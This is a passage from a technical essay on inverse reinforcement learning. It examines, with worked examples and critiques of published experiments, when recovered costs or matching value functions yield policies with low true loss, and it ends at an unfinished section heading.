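(0.5 + K²)(1 + (1 − K)² + (1 − K)⁴ + …) = (0.5 + K²)/(1 − (1 − K)²).

Each row of the table is a recovered cost with exactly the right optimal value function.

| Recovered Q | Recovered R | Induced gain | Optimal value at x = 1 under the recovered cost | True cost of the induced policy | True loss |
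|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99 | 0.01 | 1 | 25.13 | 24.13 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 0.1 | 1 | 2.68 | 1.68 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.909 | 0.1 | 0.909 | 1 | 1.34 | 0.34 |
| 0.99 | 0.0101 | 0.99 | 1 | 1.48 | 0.48 |

As K approaches 0, the loss grows without limit, roughly as 0.25/K, whereas it was bounded by 1/(1 − γ) when costs lay between 0 and 1. As K approaches 1, the loss never exceeds 0.5, because an agent that jumps almost straight to the target incurs a total cost of about 1.5. Overestimating the control cost can therefore cause a much larger loss than underestimating it, even though the optimal value functions agree exactly in both cases.

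### Fixing the price of control

If the experimenter knows R, then p determines Q through the equation Q = p²/(R + p). With p = 1 and R = 1, this gives the true value, 0.5. Knowing R is an instance of the earlier condition that the action-dependent part of the cost is known. If the experimenter knows Q instead, then p determines R, since R = p²/Q − p.

Small errors in the value function are then less serious than the earlier bound suggests. That bound has 1 − γ in the denominator, so it gives no guarantee without discounting. Suppose that R = 1 is known and the recovered p is 1.1 instead of 1. The induced gain is 1.1/2.1, or about 0.524, and the true loss is only 0.0015. A recovered p of 2 gives a loss of only 0.0625. The true excess cost of a push u is 2(u + 0.5x)², which is flat near its minimum, so a small error in the gain raises the loss roughly in proportion to the square of that error.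 Underestimating p does more harm. With a recovered p of 0.1, the gain is 0.091 and the loss is 1.93.

Fixing only the overall size of the cost may not be enough. The pairs (Q, R) = (0.9, 0.111) and (0.593, 0.686) have the same Euclidean norm, and both have the optimal value function x², but their optimal gains are 0.9 and 0.593. If the second is the true cost, optimising the first gives a total cost of 1.16 instead of 1.

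Observing the expert is more informative, because the expert's gain fixes the ratio Q/R = K²/(1 − K). Each cost in this family has only one optimal gain, so a cost that fits the expert exactly induces the expert's policy. Checking the value function then fixes only the scale of the cost, which doesn't affect the policy.

### From the gain back to the cost

Kalman (1964) studied this inverse problem in *When Is a Linear System Optimal?*, asking which performance criteria make a given control law optimal. The paper gives a complete analysis for linear systems with a single control variable and quadratic costs with constant coefficients. In the scalar system above, each gain between 0 and 1 is optimal for exactly one cost, up to scale. Gains between 1 and 2 also bring the state to zero, overshooting at each step, but no cost with positive Q and R makes them optimal.

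With several state variables, Q and R become matrices, and a cost that explains an observed gain may not exist. *Continuous-Time Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control Problem* (2018) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for such a cost to exist over a finite time and describes all the solutions. When there is none, it uses convex optimisation to find a best-fitting approximation. *Inverse Continuous-Time Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2025) studies which cost matrices one can recover from the gain when some of the others are known.

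Knowing R doesn't always let an observer work out Q from the gain. Zhang and Ringh (2023), in *Inverse optimal control for averaged cost per stage linear quadratic regulators*, prove necessary and sufficient conditions for a different Q to produce the same controlled system. A two-variable system used by Wang, Zhang and Ringh (2025), in *Consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time nonlinear stochastic systems*, makes the problem easy to see. Apart from noise, its position x₁ and velocity x₂ change according to

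x₁′ = x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.005a and x₂′ = x₂ + 0.1a.

The combination 20x₁ − x₂ becomes 20x₁ + x₂ after one step, whatever the action a. Potential shaping with Φ = δ(20x₁ − x₂)² therefore adds no term that depends on the action. At the paper's discount factor of 0.99, it adds δ(79.6x₁x₂ − 4x₁² − 0.01x₂²) and a constant. The optimal policy and R stay the same, but Q and the optimal value function change. An observer who knows only the expert's policy and R can't detect this change, but one who compares the optimal value functions can. In the scalar system with R unknown, by contrast, the gain determined the cost up to scale, while the value function did not.

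Wang and colleagues test their method on 400 versions of this system with random costs. Their costs weight x₁², x₂² and a² separately and allow no x₁x₂ term, which happens to rule out the shaping above. Given four steps of data from each of 128 starting points, their method recovers the coefficients with errors concentrated near zero.

Wang and colleagues prove less than the experiment suggests. Their theorem shows that the expert becomes nearly optimal for the estimated cost as the amount of data and the degree of the approximating polynomials grow. The estimated coefficients, after normalisation, converge to the true ones only if the solution is unique up to scale. They leave the question of when it is unique to later work, and point out that "always do nothing" is optimal for both of the costs a² and a⁴.

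Two papers give tests for whether the recovered cost is unique in particular settings. *Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse Linear Quadratic Regulation* (2026) treats a case where the dynamics are also unknown. It defines an index that, when positive, guarantees that the normalised cost is unique within the assumed structure. If the true Q is positive definite, a positive index is also necessary for uniqueness. *Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems* (2026) considers controllers that plan a fixed number of steps ahead and replan at every step. Such a controller may be consistent with a single cost, finitely many costs or a continuum of costs. If Q and R are known and only the linear terms of the cost are missing, the rank of one matrix determines whether those terms are unique.

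### Controllers built from a learned value function

Some methods learn a value function first and derive the controller from it. They use a control Lyapunov function, which is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. At every state other than the target, some control decreases it. A controller that keeps decreasing it brings the state to the target. In the scalar system, x² is such a function. A gain of K changes it to (1 − K)²x², which is smaller than x² for every K between 0 and 2.

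Tesfazgi, Lederer and Hirche (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rely on a result from control theory that every Lyapunov function is the optimal value function of some meaningful cost. They add that each Lyapunov function is optimal for "a continuum of stage costs with different optimal control laws". The costs in the table above, which all have the value function x², are an example.

The learned function alone therefore can't determine a controller, so the method also needs a formula for computing the control from it. In one discrete-time version, the control is −β times the slope of the learned function V times the effect of the control on the state. The slope is measured at the state the system would reach without control. With V = px² in the scalar system, this gives a gain of 2βp. To match an expert whose gain is 0.5, the method would learn p = 1 if β = 0.25, but p = 5 if β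 = 0.05. Both reproduce the expert perfectly, so comparing the learned function with the true optimal value function would mostly test the choice of β. Tesfazgi and colleagues themselves say that the learned function is not, in general, an optimal value function.

In *Stable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Tesfazgi, Sprandl and colleagues (2024) present a later version for continuous time that replaces β with a positive factor λ(x), which can vary with the state. For one formula for λ(x), they prove which cost the controller minimises. The control part of this cost is the agent's control cost divided by λ(x), and the state part depends on the learned function, λ(x) and the dynamics. If the learned function has the same contours as the true optimal value function, this modified cost is the original cost divided by λ(x), and the controller is also optimal for the original cost.

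The value functions' contours have to match only in shape, not in height. The functions x₁² + x₂² and (x₁² + x₂²)² have the same circular contours, so either could lead to the right policy, though comparing values would show a large error for one of them. The formula for λ(x) contains the state cost, which is unknown in the inverse problem, so Tesfazgi and colleagues propose treating λ(x) as a design choice. The stability constraints can still hold for the chosen λ(x), but how close the policy comes to the optimum under the true cost depends on how well it fits the demonstrations.

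### An experiment with nine cost features

Kamoutsi and colleagues test their linear-programming method on a one-dimensional system with noise:

x′ = −1.5x + a + noise.

The true cost is x² + a², the discount factor is 0.99, and the noise has a truncated normal distribution with σ = 1. States and actions range from −10 to 10. Without control, the state changes sign and its magnitude grows by half at every step. The learner models the cost as a weighted sum of nine features (1, x, a, xa, x², a², x²a, xa² and x²a²) and the value function as a quadratic polynomial.

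The method enforces the optimality conditions only at N randomly chosen state-action pairs, and Kamoutsi and colleagues repeat it 1,000 times for each setting. As N grows, more runs return a cost that meets the relaxed optimality conditions everywhere. The method needs far fewer samples than the theory requires. When the learner must also estimate the transition law from samples, it needs many more state-action pairs to reach the same confidence.

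One plot compares the total cost of the expert's policy with the lowest achievable total cost, from 1,000 starting states. The difference shrinks as N grows, as the theory predicts. But both totals use the learned cost instead of the true cost, x² + a², so the plot doesn't measure the true loss. Kamoutsi and colleagues set the true cost, so they could have measured the true loss, but they published neither that measurement nor a comparison with the true optimal value function.

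A calculation that ignores the truncation suggests that an exact fit would have made the expert's policy the only optimal one under the learned cost. Without truncation, the true optimal value function is about 2.62x² + 260, and the expert's action is a = 1.083x. If the fit is exact, the nine features and the quadratic value function force the excess cost to be m(a − 1.083x)² for some number m. The normalisation constraint makes m positive, so only the expert's action minimises the excess cost. Potential shaping could still make the true and learned optimal value functions very different.

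When the fit is approximate, the scale of the learned cost matters. Under the true cost, the excess cost is about 3.6(a − 1.083x)². This integrates to about 104,000 instead of the required 1, so the normalised true cost is smaller by a factor of about 104,000. A difference of 0.001 between the two curves could then correspond to a true loss of about 100, which is large compared with an optimal value of 260 at x = 0.

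The plot also uses the average of the learned costs from the 1,000 runs, to save computation. This can make the method look better than it does in a typical run. The expert's total cost is linear in the cost function, while the lowest achievable total is a minimum of linear functions, so the gap between them under the average cost can't exceed the average of the gaps in the individual runs and may be much smaller. In the earlier one-state environment, suppose half the runs recover the true costs of 1 and 2 and the other half swap them. The average cost is 1.5 for both actions, and the expert's gap under it is zero. The gap is 0 in half of the individual runs and 10 in the other half, where the learned cost induces the worst available policy.

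## Experiments in small environments where the true cost is known

In a small environment, the experimenter chooses the true cost c and can therefore measure the true loss directly. In the usual test, the experimenter solves the problem under c, generates demonstrations from the optimal policy, and gives them to the algorithm without revealing c. The experimenter then compares the recovered cost ĉ with c, or a policy optimal for ĉ with the original policy.

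*Probabilistic inverse reinforcement learning in unknown environments* (2014), a typical example, uses a 32 × 32 grid where an agent can move in four directions or stay put. An action fails with probability 0.3, in which case the agent moves in a random direction. The true reward is positive in two corner regions and negative everywhere else. The algorithm receives between 10 and 10,000 demonstrations of eight steps each, and its score is its average performance loss relative to the optimal value function.

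Not every paper scores its results this way. Several common scores compare value functions, but they differ in which policy the agent follows and which cost is used to evaluate it.

### What the usual scores measure

The simplest scores compare the two costs entry by entry, using a distance, a correlation or a cosine similarity. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* reports a cosine similarity of 0.85 on the 16 × 16 grid and gives about 0 as the expected value for a random reward. A random reward is a weak comparison. In the two-state environment, the trivial cost with the correct optimal values contains no preferences, yet its cosine similarity with the true cost is 0.58.

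Entry-by-entry scores can also count harmless differences as errors. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) recovers the reward up to a constant shift in a random environment with 18 states and on a grid with 100 states. The shift increases the distance between the true and recovered rewards but does not change the optimal policies.

Another common measure is the share of states in which the learned policy takes the expert's action. *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ratia, Montesano and Martinez-Cantin, 2012) shows that this measure can be badly misleading. In its sailing problem, a boat has to reach a goal as quickly as possible in changing wind, and the expert's total reward is −11.76. The policies learned by a maximum-likelihood method and a policy-matching method both chose the expert's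 action in 93.91% of states, but their total rewards were −11.76 and −416.44, respectively. A multiplicative-weights method matched the expert in only 85.43% of states, yet its total reward of −395.45 was slightly better than the policy-matching method's.

Most of the lost reward came from a few wrong actions that sailed into the wind, which has a weight of −100,000 in the true reward. The maximum-likelihood policy differed from the expert's in 6% of states but lost no measurable reward. Some states have more than one optimal action, as Ratia and colleagues point out, and a mismatch there does no harm.

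The remaining scores compare values. Arora and Doshi recommend one of them, the inverse learning error, which is a norm of V^π_E_c − V^π̂_c and so compares the expert's policy π_E with the learned policy π̂ under the true cost. Because the norm discards the sign of the difference, a learned policy that improves on a suboptimal expert also gets a positive error.

The expected value difference instead compares π̂ with the best possible policy, again under the true cost, and averages over starting states. Ratia and colleagues report the two averages whose difference gives this score. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020), which proposes a direct distance between rewards, traces the practice of running the learned policy and measuring its performance to the earliest work on inverse reinforcement learning.

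The table lists the policy and the cost that define each value function. The third column shows whether a score of zero guarantees that the tested policy π̂ has no true loss, and the fourth shows whether a policy with no true loss always scores zero.

| Score | Values compared | Does zero guarantee no true loss? | Does no true loss guarantee zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between costs | None | Yes | No |
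| Share of states with a different action | None | Yes, if the expert is optimal | No |
| Difference of optimal values | π̂ under ĉ; an optimal policy under c | No | No |
| Expert's gap under the recovered cost | Expert under ĉ; π̂ under ĉ | No | No |
| Inverse learning error | Expert under c; π̂ under c | Yes, if the expert is optimal | Yes, if the expert is optimal |
| Expected value difference | π̂ under c; an optimal policy under c | Yes, from the starting states | Yes |

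Ratia and colleagues found that grids with random rewards hardly separate good algorithms from bad ones, because an algorithm can do well just by finding the goal. They therefore designed one grid with a narrow passage beside a pit and another where the agent must follow a path to the goal.

### Published comparisons of optimal value functions

Published comparisons of V*_ĉ with V*_c are rare, even though both are easy to compute in a small environment. Tesfazgi and colleagues, for example, plot a learned value function against the true one in their 2024 paper on stable inverse reinforcement learning and report contours of the same shape.

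Their cost is the sum of a state cost and a quadratic control cost uᵀRu, for a continuous-time system whose dynamics the learner knows. The optimal control is −R⁻¹g(x)ᵀ∇V*(x), where g(x) describes how the control affects the state. So if R is also known, the gradient of the optimal value function determines the policy, and comparing value functions is informative. The comparison would be much less informative if the learner also had to recover R, as the scalar calculations showed.

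Other papers plot value functions that look similar, but for different purposes. *Bellman Gradient Iteration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports the correlation between an approximate value function and the optimal one for the same reward, and finds them nearly identical once an approximation parameter is large enough. This experiment tests a smooth substitute for the maximum in the Bellman equation. The paper scores the learned rewards separately, by their correlation with the true reward.

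Comparing optimal values would sometimes have rejected a good result. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) tests an algorithm on random environments with 16 states and four actions, where the true reward is 1 for any action in one particular state and 0 elsewhere. The algorithm recovers the true reward when the learned reward can depend only on the state, but recovers a shaped advantage function when the learned reward can also depend on the action. As shown earlier, the exact optimal advantage has an optimal value of zero in every state, so it would fail the comparison in any environment where the true optimal values aren't zero, even though its optimal policies are correct.

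### An inventory problem with three cost parameters

Junca and Leiva give a more detailed account of both the cost and the policy. In their inventory problem, a shop holds between 0 and 15 units. At each step it orders some number of units, which arrive at once, and then meets a random demand with a Poisson distribution and a mean of 10. Unmet demand is lost. If the shop has s units and orders a, its expected cost is

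c(s, a) = 3a + 0.5(s + a) − 15 E[min(s + a, D)],

where D is the demand. The three true parameters are therefore an order cost of 3, a holding cost of 0.5 and a selling price of 15. The discount factor is 0.9, and every stock level is equally likely at the start. Junca and Leiva report that the optimal policy restocks to 14 units.

The expert in Junca and Leiva's main example is not optimal. It behaves as if the parameters were 5, 8 and 15, and the exaggerated holding cost makes it keep too little stock. The algorithm also receives a prior guess of 4, 2 and 14. It searches for a cost that is close to this guess and under which the expert is nearly optimal, with a weight α = 0.1 on closeness to the guess. Junca and Leiva averaged the results over 1,000 runs.

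The recovered parameters were 3.4, 2.3 and 14.1. The learned policy differed from the optimal one only in the five fullest inventory states, which matter little once the shop is running. A shop that restocks to 14 units starts the next step with 11 or more only if demand is 3 or less, which happens about 1% of the time.

Junca and Leiva obtained the nearly optimal policy from an occupancy measure that their algorithm estimates alongside the cost, not by optimising the three recovered parameters. Those parameters are a least-squares summary of the learned cost, which has a separate entry for each state and action. The result therefore does not show that a poor estimate of the cost was good enough to produce a nearly optimal policy.

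A short calculation shows what the three parameters would have produced. With an order cost o, a holding cost h and a price p, it pays to restock to the smallest level y for which

Pr(D ≤ y) ≥ (p − o − h)/(p − γo).

For the recovered parameters the right-hand side is 8.4/11.04, or 0.76. The probability that demand is at most 11 is 0.70, and the probability that it is at most 12 is 0.79, so the induced policy restocks to 12. (For the true parameters the formula gives 15 instead of the published 14. The two levels differ by only about 0.2 per step, and cutting off demand above 15 in the code would explain the discrepancy.)

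Under the true cost, restocking to 12 instead of 14 loses about 26 in total, out of a discounted profit of roughly 1,100. The induced policy is therefore still good, though it is wrong at most stock levels. Starting with no stock, the optimal value is about −730 under the recovered parameters and −1,100 under the true ones. The value check would therefore have shown an error of about a third, even though the policy loses only 2 or 3% of the profit.

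Junca and Leiva also measured true performance directly in a separate experiment. They kept the suboptimal expert, supplied the true cost as the prior guess, and varied α from 0 to 0.5. For each α, they used policy evaluation (solving for the value of a fixed policy) to compute the learned policy's total cost under the true cost. The learned policy beat the expert at every α they tried. Its performance changed little with α, even though the recovered cost moved closer to the true cost as α increased.

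Another experiment used an optimal expert and a prior guess with errors of up to 100% in each parameter. The distance between the learned and true costs grew with these errors. Junca and Leiva report the recovered parameters and this distance, but not the true loss, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the error in the learned cost affected decisions.

They also compared two versions of the algorithm. One could choose any cost with entries between −1 and 1, and the other could only combine the order, holding and sales terms. The restricted version had the right structure built in, and its cost estimates converged faster. But as the number of inventory states grew, the unrestricted version produced policies with a lower true cost, so judging the versions by convergence speed would have favoured the one with worse policies.

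### A gridworld judged mostly by pictures

Junca and Leiva's other environment is a grid with obstacles that cost 1, terminal cells that cost −1, and ordinary cells that cost 0. A wind has a 20% chance of altering the intended move, and the discount factor is 0.7. To make a suboptimal expert, they stop a linear-programming solver before it reaches the optimum. The prior guess contains the correct costs for a random half of the obstacles and a random half of the terminal cells, and zeros elsewhere.

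Here the evidence about the recovered cost is mostly visual. Junca and Leiva plot the learned cost for each of the four actions. The plots look more like the true grid as α, which controls the influence of the prior guess, increases. When α is too large, however, the algorithm ignores obstacles missing from the guess. Junca and Leiva also draw an arrow in each cell for the learned policy's most likely action. With α = 0.001 or 0.005, the arrows closely resemble those for α = 0, where the prior guess has no influence.

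The pictures support the conclusion that a partly correct guess can improve the cost without changing the policy much. They don't show the true loss of any policy. A wrong arrow next to an obstacle may add a lot to the loss and one in an open area may add nothing, but they look the same in a drawing. The learned cost also has a separate map for each action, so it can depend on the action as well as the state. The guarantee for state-only costs therefore would not have applied even if the optimal values had agreed perfectly.

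The experiment also includes plots of convergence and of the duality gap, which measures how far the algorithm is from solving its own optimisation problem. That problem is built from the demonstrations, the prior guess and the learned cost, so a small gap indicates that the solver worked but does not measure true performance.

### Routes that match when the weights do not

Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a clear case where a wrong cost gave the right policy. Their Roadworld environment covers 714 road segments of the Shanghai road network. Simulated drivers give different weights to fuel use, comfort and travel time, and each takes the route to the destination with the lowest weighted total. The algorithm is meant to recover these weights by adjusting its estimates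 until its own policy uses each road segment as often as the driver does.

In every repetition the difference in road use fell to exactly zero, so the learned policies chose the same routes as the drivers, apart from routes of equal cost. But some of the recovered weights were far from the true ones. For a driver with true weights of 0 on fuel, 0.33 on comfort and 0.67 on time, the recovered weights were 0.148, 0.405 and 0.447.

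Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues explain that fuel use and travel time are correlated, because cars use less fuel per trip segment on faster roads. Shifting weight from time to fuel therefore often leaves the best route unchanged. An observer could then reproduce this driver's routes but would be wrong about whether the driver cared about fuel.

Their published averages also allow an estimate of the optimal values. Over 1,000 sampled trips, the learned policy for this driver averaged 6.795 for total fuel, 8.858 for comfort cost and 4.817 for time, in normalised units. The weighted sum is 6.15 with the true weights and 6.75 with the learned weights. The optimal values therefore differ by about 10%, although the routes are the same.

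The wrong weights do affect other comparisons. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues drew 1,000 random pairs of trips and checked whether ranking each pair by the learned weights matched the driver's own ranking. For this driver, the rankings matched 95% of the time, the lowest rate for any driver. The errors involve trips the driver would never take, so they don't affect the optimal route.

The same algorithm recovered weights almost perfectly in a firefighting environment with 1,200 states and two objectives. Professionalism means following good firefighting practice, and proximity means trying to save as many lives as possible, even under hard conditions. The simulated firefighters choose actions at random, favouring those with higher expected future rewards. How often they choose an inferior action gives evidence of how inferior it is, whereas a Roadworld driver's route reveals only which option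 is best. This difference may have helped, along with the weaker overlap between the objectives.

### Parameters that choices cannot separate

Sometimes the model itself makes the reward weights impossible to recover, however much data there is. *Gridworld navigation*, part of the documentation for the econirl software package, describes a test on an 8 × 8 grid. Five hundred simulated agents start in the top-left corner and take 20 steps each, heading for a goal in the bottom-right corner. The true reward has three weights: a penalty of 0.1 for each step outside the goal, a bonus of 10 for reaching it, and a small penalty that increases with distance from it. The agents choose actions at random, but are more likely to choose those with a higher expected total reward.

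Two estimation methods from economics reproduced the agents' choice probabilities almost exactly, with average errors of 0.0004 and 0.0081 on a scale from 0 to 1. Four inverse reinforcement learning methods had errors ranging from 0.22 to 0.62. The developers left the recovered weights and the regret out of their table because, they said, the agents' choices do not identify the weights separately.

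Their explanation is that the step and distance penalties are the same for every action in a state, so they cancel out of every choice probability. But they cancel only in the immediate reward. An agent that moves towards the goal incurs smaller penalties later, so the penalties still affect its choices. In the two-state environment, for example, the true cost depends only on the state but still determines the policy.

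Even so, no amount of data on the agents' choices can identify all three weights, because a penalty on every step until arrival has the same effect on behaviour as a larger bonus for arriving. If γ = 0.9 and the agent receives the bonus only once, removing the step penalty and raising the bonus from 10 to 10.9 changes no choice probability, but it raises the optimal value by exactly 1 in every state outside the goal. This is a special case of potential shaping.

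The developers recommend judging the methods by their choice probabilities, which is sensible here. They could also have reported the true loss on the original grid. That loss depends on the learned policy and the true reward, which are both known, so it doesn't matter that the weights are not unique.

### Recovering a cost with a shorter horizon

*On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu, 2025) tested algorithms that used a different discount factor from the expert's. The experiments covered four tasks, two on each of two kinds of grid. The expert planned with a discount factor of 0.99, and two standard algorithms then recovered a reward and computed a policy with a range of smaller discount factors.

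In all four tasks, and for every amount of expert data, some discount factor below 0.99 led to fewer errors than 0.99 did. When data were scarce, the number of errors typically fell as the discount factor increased, then rose sharply. Xu and colleagues could also find a good discount factor without knowing the true cost. They set aside 20% of the demonstrations, tried 20 discount factors on the rest, and chose the one that best predicted the actions they had set aside.

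They correctly define the loss as the largest difference between the values of the expert's policy and the learned policy under the true reward and discount factor. Their experiments, however, use a proxy, the number of states in which the two policies take different actions. The proxy is a concern in the sailing results, where the smaller discount factor clearly makes the learned policy more like the expert's, but the counts don't show how much this reduces the loss.

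Xu and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the loss. One of its terms equals the bound given earlier for planning with too low a discount factor. If recovery uses a discount factor γ̂ of 0.9 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, this term alone is 90, while the largest possible loss is 100. The bound therefore does little to explain why a value like 0.9 might work well.

Their explanation is that a smaller discount factor reduces overfitting by allowing fewer policies to be optimal. But they define the set of possible policies using a wide class of rewards, including rewards that depend on the action. For any choice of one action per state, some reward in this class makes those actions optimal even with γ̂ = 0, so the set already contains every deterministic policy. The explanation may still hold for narrower classes, such as rewards that depend only on the state.

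Changing the discount factor changes the scale of the value function. A constant cost of 1 has a value of 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99. Comparing V*_ĉ under one discount factor with V*_c under the other would mix this change of scale with any error in the recovered cost. The true loss avoids this problem because both of its terms use c and the true discount factor. The experimenter still has to pair ĉ with the discount factor that produced the policy, since planning with ĉ and 0.99 could give a different policy.

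### Testing every tied policy

Expected value difference measures the right quantity, but usually for just one policy. If several policies are optimal for ĉ, the result depends on which one the solver returns. Ties are common in grids, where an agent whose goal is up and to the right can often go up first or right first at no extra cost. In *Bellman Gradient Iteration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the average probability of an optimal action on the grid stayed below 0.9 even at high settings of the parameter that favours better actions, because many actions had equal Q-values.

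A tie between actions under ĉ is harmless if the actions also tie under c. It is a problem if their true costs differ, and testing a single policy can miss it. Suppose an experimenter computes an optimal policy for ĉ by policy iteration, which starts from some policy and changes an action only when another is strictly better. If the solver starts from the expert's policy and ĉ is trivial, no action is strictly better than any other, so the solver stops at once and returns the expert's policy. That policy has no true loss, but the recovered cost contributed nothing to this result.

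A sound test has to cover all the policies that ĉ allows. In a small environment, this takes four steps:

1. Solve for V*_ĉ and compute the excess cost of every action under ĉ.
2. In each state, keep the actions whose excess cost is at most a small tolerance τ. Call this set A_τ(s).
3. Find the highest true cost that a policy can incur using only those actions, by solving W(s) = max over a in A_τ(s) of { c(s, a) + γE[W(s′)] }.
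4. Compare W with V*_c.

With τ = 0, the difference W(s) − V*_c(s) is the largest true loss from s of any policy that is optimal for ĉ from every state. If it is zero everywhere, every such policy is optimal under the true cost. The equation for W is an ordinary Bellman equation with a maximum in place of the minimum, so it has exactly one solution and takes about as long to solve as the original problem. Solving it avoids having to list the policies, which would be impractical even for a grid with two tied actions in each of 100 states, since that grid has 2¹⁰⁰ deterministic optimal policies.

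Take the trivial cost with the true optimal values in the two-state environment. Every action has zero excess cost under it, so the second step keeps them all. The third step becomes

W(L) = 1 + 0.9 max{W(L), W(R)} and W(R) = 0.9 max{W(L), W(R)}.

The solution is W(L) = 10 and W(R) = 9. The worst policy stays in L forever, moving there first if it starts in R. Since V*_c is 1 in L and 0 in R, the worst loss is 9 from either state. This is the largest loss possible, although the value check shows no error.

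The table compares the scores for an agent that starts in L. The expert's policy is to leave L and remain in R.

| Recovered cost | Policy the solver returns | Error in optimal value | States with the expert's action | True loss of that policy | Worst true loss over ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial, with the true values | Expert's policy | 0 | 2 of 2 | 0 | 9 |
| Trivial, with the true values | Always stay | 0 | 1 of 2 | 9 | 9 |
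| 2c | Expert's policy | 1 | 2 of 2 | 0 | 0 |
| c shaped with Φ(L) = −2 | Expert's policy | 2 | 2 of 2 | 0 | 0 |

Only the last column marks the trivial cost as unsafe in both rows and the other two costs as safe. The trivial cost has the smallest error in optimal value.

An experimenter could also average over the tied policies. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) considers averaging the true performance of all the policies that are optimal for the learned reward. It rejects the idea for its own environments, where long tasks and continuous states make optimal policies intractable to compute, and instead scores how well the learned reward ranks trajectories. In a small environment the average is feasible to compute, but it depends on how the experimenter weights the tied choices. For the trivial cost, the average loss from L over the four deterministic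 policies is 5.57, while a policy that chooses between tied actions with equal probability loses 4.5. Neither number is an upper bound on the loss, because an algorithm may still return a policy that loses 9.

The worst-case test is also less strict than requiring the two costs to have identical sets of optimal policies. *Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) uses that requirement as one of its standards for judging a recovered reward. The paper studies how to hide a reward from an observer, so every similarity between the two rewards matters there. Near-optimality only requires the induced policies to be good under c. If two routes are optimal under c but only one of them is optimal under ĉ, the sets differ but the true loss is zero.

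The tolerance τ lets the test keep actions that are nearly tied for optimal. If we raise the trivial cost by 0.001 for staying in L and for leaving R, as before, the expert's policy is the only optimal one, so the worst loss is zero with τ = 0. With τ = 0.001, the test keeps every action and the worst loss is 9. Under the true cost, the wrong actions have an excess cost of 0.9, so the worst loss is zero for any τ below 0.9.

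The right τ depends on how accurately the experimenter knows ĉ. If estimation error could change each entry of ĉ by up to α, it could change both the Q-values and the optimal values by up to α/(1 − γ). A tolerance of 2α/(1 − γ) therefore keeps every action that such an error could make optimal. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.0001, τ is 0.002, which is enough to expose the near-tie. Repeated runs of the algorithm on fresh demonstrations would give a rough estimate of α. An experimenter can also plot the worst loss against τ to see how small a τ makes it jump.

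## Checks when the true cost is hidden or the dynamics change

Every score in the last section that measures the true loss requires the true cost c, which is known only on a test bench. In practice, people use inverse reinforcement learning because they don't know c, so an analyst can compute V*_ĉ but has no V*_c to compare it with. More demonstrations can't determine V*_c, because potential shaping changes it without changing the expert's behavior.

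The true loss also depends on c, but only through the excess costs of the actions the policy takes. Demonstrations carry information about excess costs, so it may be possible to bound the loss without knowing c.

### Bounding the loss from demonstrations

In *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Niekum (2017) ask how badly a policy could do under the costs that the demonstrations make plausible. They assume the expert takes action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(−ωQ*_c(s, a)), where a larger ω means a more reliable expert. They also assume the reward is a weighted sum of known state features, with a uniform prior over weights whose absolute values sum to 1. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior distribution over costs.

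The method draws many costs from this posterior with a random walk that visits each cost in proportion to its probability. For each sampled cost, it solves the decision problem and computes the policy's expected value difference, with the sampled cost in place of the true one. It then sorts these losses and reads off a high percentile. To allow for sampling error, it goes slightly further up the list than the percentile itself. With 1,000 samples, a 95% confidence bound on the 95th percentile is the 961st smallest loss, not the 950th. (This calculation treats the samples as independent, which the steps of a random walk are not, so the allowance is probably too small.)

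Trivial costs satisfy every optimality condition for any expert, but they predict the expert's actions poorly. In the two-state environment, a trivial cost gives staying and moving equal probability. With ω = 5, the true cost gives the correct action a probability of 98.9%. After ten correct actions, the likelihood ratio is about 900 to 1 in favour of the true cost. This comparison depends only on excess costs, because adding the same number to every Q-value in a state leaves the choice probabilities unchanged.

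Brown and Niekum tested the method on 200 random 9 × 9 grids with eight types of terrain, γ = 0.9, and a 30% chance of slipping sideways on each move. The policy came from Abbeel and Ng's apprenticeship learning. With one demonstration of 100 steps, the bound on the 95th percentile exceeded the true loss by 0.94 on average. The average excess fell to 0.25 with five demonstrations and 0.13 with nine. The bound held in 98% of trials.

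An older bound from Syed and Schapire exceeded the true loss by 143, 64 and 48 with the same numbers of demonstrations. It was useless here, because rewards in these grids can differ by at most 1 between cells and so no policy can lose more than 10. The older bound would have needed 23,146 demonstrations to match the new method's result with one.

A driving simulation had no true cost, only a demonstration of 100 steps of safe driving and three policies to rank. The baseline was a simpler method that compares how often the policy and the demonstration encounter each feature, such as a lane or a collision, and takes the largest difference as its bound.

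| Policy | Collisions | Bound from the posterior | Bound from feature counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 0.85 | 5.51 |
| Stays on the road, ignores cars | 13.65 | 1.09 | 1.93 |
| Stays on the road, aims for cars | 42.75 | 2.44 | 4.11 |

The feature-count bound ranks the safe policy last because the demonstrator used all the lanes and the safe policy prefers one. The posterior bound ranks the policies correctly, since a demonstrator who keeps steering around cars probably cares about collisions, not lanes.

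The bound's accuracy depends on its model of the expert. When the demonstrators acted at random 20% of the time, setting ω to 50 made the method treat their mistakes as deliberate, and the bound was often below the true loss. Values of ω above 1 and up to 10 gave accurate bounds, but an analyst who doesn't know c has no obvious way to find this range. The "95% confidence" covers only sampling error, not a missing feature or a bad prior. When behaviour can't separate two weights (for example, those on fuel and travel time on the Shanghai roads), the way the posterior divides the weight between them depends largely on the prior.

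### Comparing costs with the shaping removed

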